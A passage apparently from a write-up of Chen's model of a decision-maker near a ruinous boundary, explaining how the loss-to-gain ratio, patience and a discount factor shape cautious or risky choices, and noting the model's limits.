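A loss lowers the value of the position by D(1/z − 1) and a win raises it by D(1 − z), so the drop is 1/z times the rise. For p = 0.65 and γ = 0.95, this ratio is 2.14. The general formula, which allows losses and wins of different sizes, had a median error of 0.14 per cent across 343 growing configurations.

With this ratio, the decision-maker still accepts favourable bets far from the boundary, where D is so small that she always takes the risky action. Near ruin, she is cautious only if she is patient enough. With a discount factor close enough to 0, the risky action's immediate advantage of 4.1 units would outweigh the loss of future rewards, and she would take it there too.

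Chen claims only that a catastrophic state is enough to produce these patterns, not that it explains how people behave. The patterns persisted when a simple learning program had to discover the policy by trial and error, and when each move included random noise of up to half the size of a loss. But the model has only one quantity, two actions and one boundary. It leaves out other choices a firm may have, such as borrowing, insuring itself or leaving a declining market, any of which might be better than a last gamble.
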